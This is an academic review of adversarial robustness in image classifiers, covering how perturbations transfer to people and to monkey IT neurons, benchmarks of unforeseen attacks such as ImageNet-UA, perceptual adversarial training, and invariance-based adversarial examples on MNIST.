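A budget of 30 is ten times the training budget. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, it changes each colour value by about 20/255. Gaziv and colleagues call the alterations small because two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart and random noise of size 30 leaves people's answers unchanged. Guo, Lee and colleagues took a stricter view in an earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022). They noted that above 20 one can fool people without any network by pasting in a picture of the target.

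Pasting is a poor explanation for the whole result. A budget of 30 does allow a patch of about 35 by 35 pixels that differs from its background by half the full range. But targeted alterations from the network trained at a budget of 3 passed the researchers' threshold for an effect, a 10% probability of the target answer, at a budget of about 9, which allows a patch of only 10 by 10 pixels.

A more serious limitation is that people had to pick one of nine animals, so "crab" may mean only that the picture looked more like a crab than like the other eight. When the alterations started from pure noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, more often than with photographs, although the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing.

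Gaziv and colleagues also compared how sensitive people and networks are to altered images. They could not optimise an attack against a person directly, so for a fair comparison they showed the images to a second robust network, trained from a different random start. The alterations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as this network's. Across a wide range of alterations between those sizes, the network often no longer chose the original category, while people still did.

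The best evidence for shared features comes from networks trained with a moderate ℓ2 budget. The network trained with a budget of 1 agreed with people less than the one trained at 3, and the one trained at 10 needed slightly larger alterations to change people's answers. Networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets, the most common kind on the leaderboards, produced much weaker targeted effects than those trained with ℓ2 budgets.

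### Neurons in the monkey visual cortex

Guo and colleagues, from the same laboratory, also looked for this overlap inside the brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway by which primates recognise objects. They used a robust network to predict each site's response, altered images to change the predicted response as much as possible, showed the monkey the altered images, and improved the model with the new recordings over six days. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in response within an ℓ2 budget, divided by the normal variation of the response across unaltered images.

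On this measure, units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the neural sites, while units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive. The true gap between the sites and the robust networks could be larger, because Guo and colleagues attacked the networks with full access but the sites only through an imperfect model. At a budget of 10, perturbed pictures from a site's least preferred category drove it to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from its favourite category. Yet the perturbed pictures usually didn't look like the favourite category.

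Guo and colleagues asked how perception can be so stable if the responses of its neurons are so easily changed. *A comment on Guo et al* (2022) argues that robust single neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system, so the recordings imply nothing about the robustness of perception as a whole. This seems right, and the same objection applies to any claim that robust networks see as we do because their units are about as sensitive as neurons.

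Controlling several neurons at once is a harder test than sensitivity. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) fitted a robust ResNet-50 to groups of typically ten IT sites. Overnight they designed image alterations to shift the group's activity in one chosen direction and no other, then tested them the next day. In the main experiments, with three macaques, the intended shift averaged 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal activity and was about two and a half times as large as the unintended change. The network predicted fairly well which directions would be easy but overestimated the effects.

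The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. If the activity of IT neurons can change this much when a picture's appearance barely changes, a network could predict those neurons without categorizing pictures as people do. The study also focused on one robust network, so its main results can't show what adversarial training contributed.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to sites in the face-selective regions of IT cortex. The two networks predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. For the five most reliable sites, they then used each network to alter ten photographs in eleven steps, from images meant to suppress the response to images meant to strengthen it. In the first monkey, the correlation between the intended and the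 measured response was 0.86 for the robust network's images and 0.47 for the standard network's. In the second monkey, it was 0.71 and 0.31.

The sample was small, with only five sites per animal, all in regions specialised in faces, but other studies have found results in the same direction. A conference abstract in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) also reports consistent control with a robust vision transformer. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prince and colleagues' 2026 study again found stronger control with adversarially trained networks.

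According to the summary of this work in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, a conference abstract of May 2026, networks that fail at control tend to produce fine-grained patterns to which neurons respond less, but some of them can still predict which images made by other networks will work. These networks must already contain features that matter to the neurons, but they use the perturbation budget on fine patterns when they design an image themselves. Adversarial training may therefore help mainly by removing such patterns, so that features that networks also learn in standard training can determine the direction of the change. That would explain the difference in control without any new human-like concepts.

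### Partial overlap

Transfer from networks to people or neurons is evidence of shared features, but the network may also use features that people or neurons don't. Suppose a robust network's score for "bird" rises with the outline of a beak and with a certain coarse texture that means nothing to people. An attack that raises the score will add both. People see the beak and answer "bird", which counts as successful transfer. They would have given the same answer without the texture, so their answer can't show that the network relies on it. Reznik and colleagues point out more generally that partial correspondence between two systems is enough to produce such transfer, so transfer doesn't establish that the two systems draw category boundaries in the same places.

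If the boundaries coincided, people and the network would change their answers at the same point along every path from one image to another. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's data contradict this for paths generated using the network, where people change their answers about twice as far from the starting image as the network does. These paths favour the network most, because each follows features it is known to respond to. Harder tests would be a path that changed only the texture, or one that altered the beak without changing the network's score.

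## Attacks of a kind not used in training

A larger budget allows larger alterations of the same kind, but an attacker can also switch to another kind, such as changing a few pixels strongly instead of all of them slightly, bending the picture, or covering it with snow. People can recognise objects despite many such changes. If adversarial training gave a classifier the features that people use, the classifier should also tolerate some of these changes.

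### What robustness in one norm guarantees

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one of them by 0.5, about 16 times as much as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. An attacker who spreads the ℓ2 budget evenly over k values can change each by 0.5/√k, which equals 8/255 when k is 254. With fewer values, each change can be larger than any made in ℓ∞ training. An ℓ∞ attacker, however, can change all 3,072 values by 8/255, which would take three and a half times the ℓ2 budget.

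Robustness to ℓ∞ changes guarantees little robustness to ℓ2 changes, and vice versa. A classifier that withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 changes only up to about 0.03, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget. One that withstands every ℓ2 change up to 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ∞ changes only up to 2.3/255.

The invented detector from the first section relied on a pattern spread over the whole picture. A detector could instead rely on a single bright dot with an amplitude of 100/255 in one colour value. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 would leave 92/255 of the dot, so ℓ∞ training would not discourage the detector from using it. An ℓ2 attack at 0.5 could lower that value by more than 127/255 and reverse the detector's answer.

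### Features that resist only one attack

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness to one attack can rule out robustness to another. They used the model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. If 10,000 weak features each average 0.03 in the direction of the label, their sum averages 300.

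As in the first section, an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one, which is either +1 or −1. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but using the same budget on the weak features lowers their sum only from 300 to 298.

Using both kinds of feature doesn't help. Imagine an input whose strong feature points to class A and whose weak features point to class B. An ℓ∞ attacker may have reversed the weak features of an A, or an ℓ1 attacker may have reversed the strong feature of a B. The two cases look identical, so no classifier can get both right. Tramèr and Boneh showed that for every classifier, the error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They proved nearly the same result for ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature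 to where the classifier no longer detects it.

Real photographs have many more features than this model, and Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that the theorem applies to them. In experiments on CIFAR-10, they used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, enough to switch seven colour values from 0 to 1. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose either kind for each image. A network trained on ℓ1 attacks classified 53.1% correctly against the same attacker, so the conflict is less strict than in the model.

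Rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels are a more telling case, because they hardly affect people's ability to recognize an image. The worst combination for each image reduced a standard network's accuracy to 5.9%. The ℓ∞-trained network was much more resistant to faint noise, but its accuracy here was still only about 9%, based on the published averages.

### ImageNet-UA

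The largest collection of such tests is ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that the designer of a defence is not supposed to use in training. Its two versions have different attacks and scores. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with six test attacks. In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the paper under the same title, expanded the collection to 19 attacks and chose eight for the main score.

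Most of these attacks don't adjust pixels directly. Each has a function A that turns an image x and a list of settings δ into an altered image A(x, δ). PGD then searches for the settings that mislead the classifier most, within a limit on the size of δ. The eight attacks in the 2023 version alter an image as follows:

- Elastic moves each pixel to a slightly different place, with neighbouring pixels moving together, so that the picture bends.
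- JPEG changes the frequency values that the JPEG format stores for each small patch, then converts them back into pixels.
- Snow adds snowflakes and adjusts the brightness of each one.
- Gabor covers the picture with a striped noise pattern.
- Wood overlays concentric rings, like the grain of a plank.
- Glitch greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
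- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons and adjusts their colours and borders.
- Pixel divides the picture into blocks and decides how far to blur each block into a single colour.

A fair average requires attacks of comparable strength, and a limit of 0.1 on the movement of pixels has no obvious equivalent for snowflakes. In the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues calibrated each attack by training networks against it. They call the best accuracy that such training achieves at a given size ε the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. The smallest useful size costs a specially trained network almost no accuracy. The largest pushes its accuracy below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people. Between these limits, they chose six sizes whose ATA values came closest to those of the ℓ∞ attack. A classifier's score against attack A is then

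UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of its accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the six ATA values)

For Elastic, the six ATA values are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which sum to 402.3. A score of 50 therefore corresponds to an average accuracy of about 34%, half of what training on Elastic itself can achieve. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. The table gives results from the 2019 version for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

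| Training | Unaltered images | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against the six test attacks (mUAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training carries over to other attacks. Training with ℓ2 improved the results against every test attack except Fog, including bending and snow, which are quite unlike ℓ2 noise. But the best classifier still reaches only half the score of networks trained for each attack. With ℓ∞ training, increasing the budget eventually reduces robustness to other attacks. Between 4/255 and 16/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks, the usual measure of robustness, rises by 17 points, while the score against the other attacks falls by almost 5.

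### Comparison with people and standard networks

The 2023 version uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a simpler score, which is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at a medium size. Kaufmann and colleagues also had people label images altered by each attack. For each image, four people either chose a label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted, and the majority answer counted. The table compares the labellers' accuracy with that of three robust networks and one standard network. ConvNeXt is a more recent design than ResNet-50.

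| Attack (2023 version) | ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | ConvNeXt, ℓ∞-trained | ConvNeXt-V2, standard | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 56.1% | 76.1% | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| JPEG | 6.9% | 39.7% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 93.4% |
| Elastic | 11.8% | 11.9% | 23.8% | 39.1% | 92.0% |
| Wood | 23.9% | 19.4% | 47.9% | 34.4% | 91.4% |
| Glitch | 14.4% | 12.2% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 80.2% |
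| Kaleidoscope | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 16.1% | 93.0% |
| Pixel | 5.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 15.5% | 92.6% |
| Snow | 15.6% | 15.4% | 30.2% | 4.0% | 90.0% |
| Gabor | 1.2% | 2.5% | 12.8% | 23.1% | 93.4% |
| Average of the eight | 10.0% | 13.9% | 22.3% | 19.2% | about 91% |

The human figures come from an easier test, with images from 200 classes, and the attacks were designed to fool networks, not people. But these differences can hardly explain a gap of 90 points on Kaleidoscope, which lays coloured polygons over a photograph. People see the polygons clearly and ignore them, while the robust ConvNeXt correctly classifies one image in forty. It has learned to ignore faint changes, but not to separate an object from something laid over it.

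Of the two ConvNeXts, the standard network has no resistance to ℓ∞ attacks, yet it does better than the robust one on five of the eight attacks. It is also larger and trained on more images, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of adversarial training alone. A standard ConvNeXt of the same size and design as the robust one is a better comparison, and it averages only 9.7%. Adversarial training therefore helps, but so do scale, more data and better pretraining, whose gains are spread differently across the attacks. Robust training raises accuracy most on JPEG and Snow, where the standard network is close to zero.

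DINOv2, a large network without adversarial training, has the highest score (27.7%) in the table that Kaufmann and colleagues highlight, but the benchmark may overestimate its robustness. All eight benchmark attacks rely on PGD, which left DINOv2 with 15.3% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255, while stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to 0.0%. The standard ConvNeXt-V2 is a safer example because plain PGD already lowers its ℓ∞ accuracy to zero.

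Kaufmann and colleagues also applied their attacks with random settings instead of optimised ones. The standard ResNet-50 then averaged 55.2% accuracy, the ℓ2-trained one 43.2% and the ℓ∞-trained one 40.6%. The robust networks were less accurate to begin with, so all three kept roughly three quarters of their accuracy on unaltered images. The robust networks were thus about as vulnerable to ordinary snow or stripes as the standard one. Adversarial training helped only when an attacker searched for the worst snow or stripes, which reduced the standard network to 1.6%, the ℓ2-trained one to 13.9% and the ℓ∞-trained one to 10.0%. That advantage is useful for security, but people's tolerance of snow doesn't depend on whether it has been optimised.

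### Training against a measure of visibility

If the trouble lies in the choice of norm, a better measure of what people notice might solve it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced pixel distance with LPIPS, a distance computed from the activations of a neural network. They pass two images through the network, normalise the activations φ in each layer, and take the Euclidean distance between the results:

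d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Perceptual adversarial training keeps the min-max objective but lets the attacker change an image in any way, as long as its perceptual distance from the original, measured by a neural network, stays below a limit. This single limit allows faint noise, slight bending and slight changes of colour. The network can be the classifier itself or a separate one, such as AlexNet, an older image classifier.

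To check the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk an original photograph and an altered version, each for one second with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and asked whether the two were the same. Participants called 7%, 11% and 39% of the pairs different at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, respectively. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so changes at 2/255 are almost invisible. At 8/255, many changes are visible, at least on photographs of ImageNet size. ℓ∞ attacks are usually described as imperceptible, which is fair for the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 but not for 8/255.

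Across seven kinds of attack at three sizes each, the average AlexNet distance correlated closely with how often people saw a difference (r = 0.94). This supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but it is weaker evidence about single images because the correlation uses averages. Laidlaw and colleagues used the ratings to choose budgets at which five ordinary attacks were about equally visible, then tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100. The last column shows the share of images that a network classified correctly under all five attacks.

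| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Bending | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Bending | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
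| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The ℓ∞-trained network keeps more than half its answers under ℓ∞ attack and almost none under an ℓ2 attack that people find about equally hard to see. Training on recolouring has practically no effect on robustness to any other attack. ℓ2 training transfers better than ℓ∞ training, as it does in both versions of ImageNet-UA. Gaziv and colleagues found the same order when they tested which networks' alterations change people's answers. Perceptual training does best overall, even though it includes none of the five attacks.

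This improvement is limited to changes near the threshold of visibility. On the eight mostly conspicuous attacks of the 2023 ImageNet-UA, tested on ImageNet-100, perceptual training scored 26.2%. Kaufmann and colleagues report the best result for training with a single norm as 25.0% in their table but 22.6% in their text, so the advantage is between one and four points. It is probably this small because rings, polygons and snowflakes change an image by much more than the perceptual budget permits. People still recognize objects after many changes that they can plainly see, but training based on a measure of visibility does not teach a classifier to do the same.

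The method is far from secure even within its own threat model. Laidlaw and colleagues designed an attack that searches directly within the LPIPS limit. It reduced the accuracy of their best ImageNet-100 classifier to 2.4%, with alterations they describe as imperceptible. LPIPS is computed from a network's activations, so an attacker may find changes that have a small LPIPS distance for reasons unrelated to human vision. But the visibility ratings included this attack, and they don't suggest that such changes explain most of its success.

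### A bound on the loss under unseen attacks

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal ask when robustness should transfer to attacks not used in training. They divide a classifier into a feature extractor and a final part that turns the features into an answer. For each image, they take the greatest distance between the features of any two versions that an attack could produce. They call the average of this distance over all images the extractor's variation under that attack.

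The bound holds because a small change in the features can raise the loss only slightly if the final part reacts smoothly to its input. The extra loss under an unseen attack is therefore at most a constant times the variation under that attack, plus an error from having a limited number of images. The constant measures how sharply the loss can react to a change in the features.

A designer can't measure the variation under an attack that nobody has thought of yet. The bound is useful in training only if a small variation under the known attack also implies a small one under the unseen attack. That may hold for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it for faint noise and a rotation. An extractor can give almost the same features for every noisy copy of a picture and completely different ones for a tilted copy.

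Dai and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that penalises variation under the known attack. Kaufmann and colleagues found that adding this penalty to perceptual training raised the ImageNet-UA score from 26.2% to 29.5%, the best result in that comparison, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 69.4%. *Position* (2024), a paper on defending against many kinds of attack, describes this trade-off as a general feature of such penalties. It adds that researchers still understand little about which other attacks a given defence will resist.

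### Training on more kinds of attack

These failures might come from training on too few kinds of attack. If a network fails on rotated pictures, its designers can add rotations to the training, then snow, then polygons. Tramèr and Boneh tested two ways of training on several attacks. One trains on the most damaging attack for each image, and the other trains on all of them.

The approach works for the attacks on the list, but conflict between them limits accuracy. On CIFAR-10, choosing the most damaging attack raised accuracy against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks to 61.1%, from 53.1% for the better of the two specialised networks. Without the conflict, 66.2% would have been possible. For ℓ∞ attacks and rotations together, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with a possible 71.0%. The networks classified every attacked training image correctly, so they had the capacity to fit both attacks but partly memorised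 the images instead of learning features that work on new ones.

The method failed on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Tramèr and Boneh trained one network on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and it seemed to resist all three. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This blocks ℓ∞ attacks because most pixels in these images are black and the attacker can't change them enough to cross the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can change a few pixels enough, but PGD can't identify which ones because the gradient below the threshold is zero. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced the network's accuracy to about 52%.

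An attacker can also combine two of the listed attacks by dividing the budget between them, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. When Tramèr and Boneh combined ℓ∞ noise with rotations this way, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise had less effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Attacks not used in training matter most for the question of shared features, and the evidence from them is divided. In the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, joint training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks raised the score only from 50.7 to 50.9 and took twice the computation. Joint training on ℓ∞ and Elastic attacks did worse against Elastic than training on Elastic alone. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on four kinds of attack at once and obtained 21.4% accuracy against all four together, but only 1.1% against their perceptual attack. Perceptual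 training, which used none of the four, reached 27.8% against them in a quarter of the time, though with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

The best support for the reply comes from the 2023 version. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a network trained against several norms with Meta Noise Generation, a method that learns which noise to add during training. It scored 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 form of the benchmark, compared with 39.8% for ℓ∞ training. None of the eight test attacks had been used to train it, so training against varied attacks can improve resistance to new ones. However, networks trained on a single norm with 50 million synthetic images did about as well, scoring 51.2% for ℓ2 and 51.5% for ℓ∞, and were more accurate on unaltered images.

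A longer list of attacks also requires more human judgment, because someone has to choose a size limit for each new one. Even at the medium size in ImageNet-UA, people marked 16% of the Glitch images as too corrupted or ambiguous to label.

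## Digits that change class while the prediction stays the same

The attacks described so far are meant to change a classifier's prediction without changing how people would label the image. An alteration can also do the opposite, turning a 3 into a 5 for human readers while the classifier still predicts "3". A robustness benchmark records this as a success because it compares the prediction with the original image's label.

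Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, called such images invariance-based adversarial examples. A stricter definition comes from Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. If f is the classifier and O(x), as before, is people's label, an altered version x* of a correctly classified image x must meet three conditions:

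- The classifier keeps its answer: f(x*) = f(x).
- People change theirs to another class: O(x*) ≠ O(x).
- The alteration stays within the budget: ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

Without the budget, any ordinary 8 that the classifier mistakes for a 3 would count as an altered version of a 3.

Standard networks also ignore changes that matter to people. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards, from its final values to the picture that produces them. It uses 1,000 of these values as class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one ImageNet photograph with the other values of a second photograph and computed the matching picture. It looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. They attributed this to the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using more evidence than it needs to predict the label.

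### When the budget crosses a class boundary

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argue in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training may make this worse, an argument Tramèr and colleagues developed further. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to give the same answer everywhere within a ball of radius ε around each image. If the boundary between two classes, as people see them, runs through that ball, the classifier has to ignore it.

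In a toy example, each image consists of only two numbers, u and v. People read an image as a "3" if u is below 0.5 and as a "5" otherwise, regardless of v. One training image, a 3, lies at (0, 0).

- With ε = 0.4, the ball contains only 3s. The point (0, 1) is also a 3 but lies outside the ball, so the classifier may call it "5".
- With ε = 1.1, the ball includes (0, 1), but also (0.7, 0), which people read as "5". The classifier has to call it "3".
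- With ε = 0.8, both errors are possible.

No radius prevents both errors, because the nearest 5s are closer to the training image than some of the 3s are. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with people if images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could store a single example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example. An imperfect distance could still make both errors rarer than the ℓp norms do.

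### Altering handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, whose images have 28 by 28 pixels with brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Their attack tries to change people's answers and doesn't consult any classifier. One version limits the ℓ0 norm, the number of pixels changed. For an image of an 8, it works as follows:

1. Collect all training images of other digits.
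2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize them slightly, to align them with the 8 without changing what they show.
3. Choose the image that now differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3.
4. Mark the pixels whose brightness differs by more than 0.5 and group them into clusters.
5. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use an image generator trained on digits to judge which results look like a real 3.

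The last step halves the number of changed pixels, because some clusters contribute nothing to the change of class. Successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

The ℓ∞ version picks a target digit that is easy to reach, such as a 4 or a 7 for a 1. It aligns an image of that digit in the same way and moves every pixel of the original towards it by at most ε. With ε = 0.4, a black pixel can become a fairly dark grey (0.4), which is enough to add a visible stroke. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

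Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

| Alteration | Images that changed class for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, handmade | 88% |

The automated figures may be slightly too high. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues lists the same 55% and 21% in its table, but according to its text, only 48 and 14 of the 100 images met the 70% rule. The higher figures probably include images for which a new digit was the most common answer but didn't reach 70%.

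### A certified classifier that misses the change

The best-known result concerns a classifier from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They used certified training, a relative of adversarial training. It calculates how far each value inside the network could move under any alteration within the budget, whereas PGD searches for a harmful alteration. The calculation gives an upper limit on the loss, and training reduces that limit. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the classifier was guaranteed to label about 88% of test images correctly under any alteration within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 87% for the version they tested.

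They ran this classifier on all 100 automated images with ε = 0.4, including those that had not changed class for people. It gave the original label for 96 of them. Its answers matched people's in 60% of cases according to the paper's introduction and 63% according to the results section. On the 50 handmade images, its answers matched people's in only 12% of cases.

The difference between 60% and 12% mostly reflects how often each set of alterations changed people's answers. The classifier changed its label for only four of the 100 automated images, so it agreed with people on at most four of the 37 digits that they read differently after the alteration. Nearly all the agreement on these images comes from digits that people still read as before. The handmade alterations left few such digits because they changed 88% of them.

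Zhang and colleagues' proof is still correct. It guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same for any change within the budget of a certified image, so if someone can draw a different digit within that budget, the classifier is certain to miss the change.

### More robust networks agree with people less

Tramèr and colleagues also tested other classifiers, this time only on digits that people now saw as a different class. The table shows how often each classifier gave the new label. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier that first turns every pixel black or white.

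| Classifier | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ at 0.3 | ℓ∞ at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD training, ℓ2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

By the usual measure, Binary-ABS has 60% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. But it correctly classified only 8% of the digits whose true class had changed within that budget.

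The comparison with a standard network is less reliable than it looks in the table. Only 21 automated images changed class at 0.3, so the standard network's 33% is only seven images. The result also depends on which standard network is used. The one in the 2019 paper gave the new label for 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images, almost the same as the ℓ∞-trained network in that paper (56% and 0%).

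Better evidence comes from networks with the same design but different perturbation budgets in training. As the ℓ∞ budget rose from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed with people less often about the changed digits. Training with ℓ1 budgets had the same effect on the ℓ0 images. Even networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 missed more changes than the standard network.

The unwanted invariance also extended beyond the training budget, although robustness did not. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy under a PGD attack at 0.3, but it still missed more of the digits whose class had changed at 0.3 than a standard network did. At 0.3, it was therefore both too sensitive to changes that people ignore and not sensitive enough to changes that they notice.

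This seems to conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that it is hard to give two different-looking images the same representation in a robust network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that they themselves measured the network's final answer under limited alterations, not its representation. A new stroke can change the representation, but not enough to change the answer.

### Robust features that people do not use

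A classifier can ignore such changes and still do well on the MNIST test set because the set contains hardly any such digits. If the training data included a 4 within the perturbation budget of a 1, no classifier could satisfy the objective for both images. But MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. This leaves wide gaps between the classes, so a classifier can extend its predictions into those gaps without contradicting any label.

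The prediction must then depend on something that an attacker cannot reverse within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to predict the digit 8 in MNIST. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6, so the count hardly changes. This count is a robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

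They also constructed a model with such a feature. Each input has a first feature of +0.5 or −0.5, and people judge the class by its sign. A second feature is +1 or −1 and means nothing to people, but it matches the class in, say, 99% of the cleaned training data. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has 99% robust accuracy, and its prediction stays the same when the first feature changes. Adversarial training at this budget would favour this classifier.

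### Evidence on colour images

MNIST suits the argument unusually well. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large alterations, and they expected the same trade-off on other datasets once training improved. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and even at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for only about a third of the CIFAR-10 test images.

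For some CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation within the allowed budget can change the class that people see, as with the images that Bartoldson and colleagues call deceptive. The network changed its answer along with people, so these images are not invariance-based adversarial examples. But a future classifier could gain 2.8 points on the benchmark by giving these images their original labels, and it would then disagree with people about all of the images.

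In an ImageNet example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size is invisible. A classifier whose prediction stayed the same under every ℓ2 change of this size would have to give both images the same label. Robust ImageNet networks usually train against much smaller changes, such as 3, so the example shows a problem that training against larger changes would cause, not a known failure of current networks.

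Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, look for image changes that leave a network's prediction the same, without setting a fixed limit on the size of the change. They start with a photograph of one thing, such as a goose, and move it in small steps towards a photograph of a dog. From each step they remove the part that would change the network's confidence in "goose", and they add a small correction to keep that confidence high. After 400 steps, the picture looks like the dog, but a standard ResNet-50 still classifies it as "goose" with high confidence.

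The method also worked on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, though less completely. The final pictures had an average LPIPS distance of 0.057 from the target photographs, compared with 0.002 for the standard network. For DeiT-S, a vision transformer, the distance rose from 0.024 to 0.219, and the pictures from the robust version kept visible traces of the original. By this measure, adversarial training made the networks somewhat more sensitive to the change.

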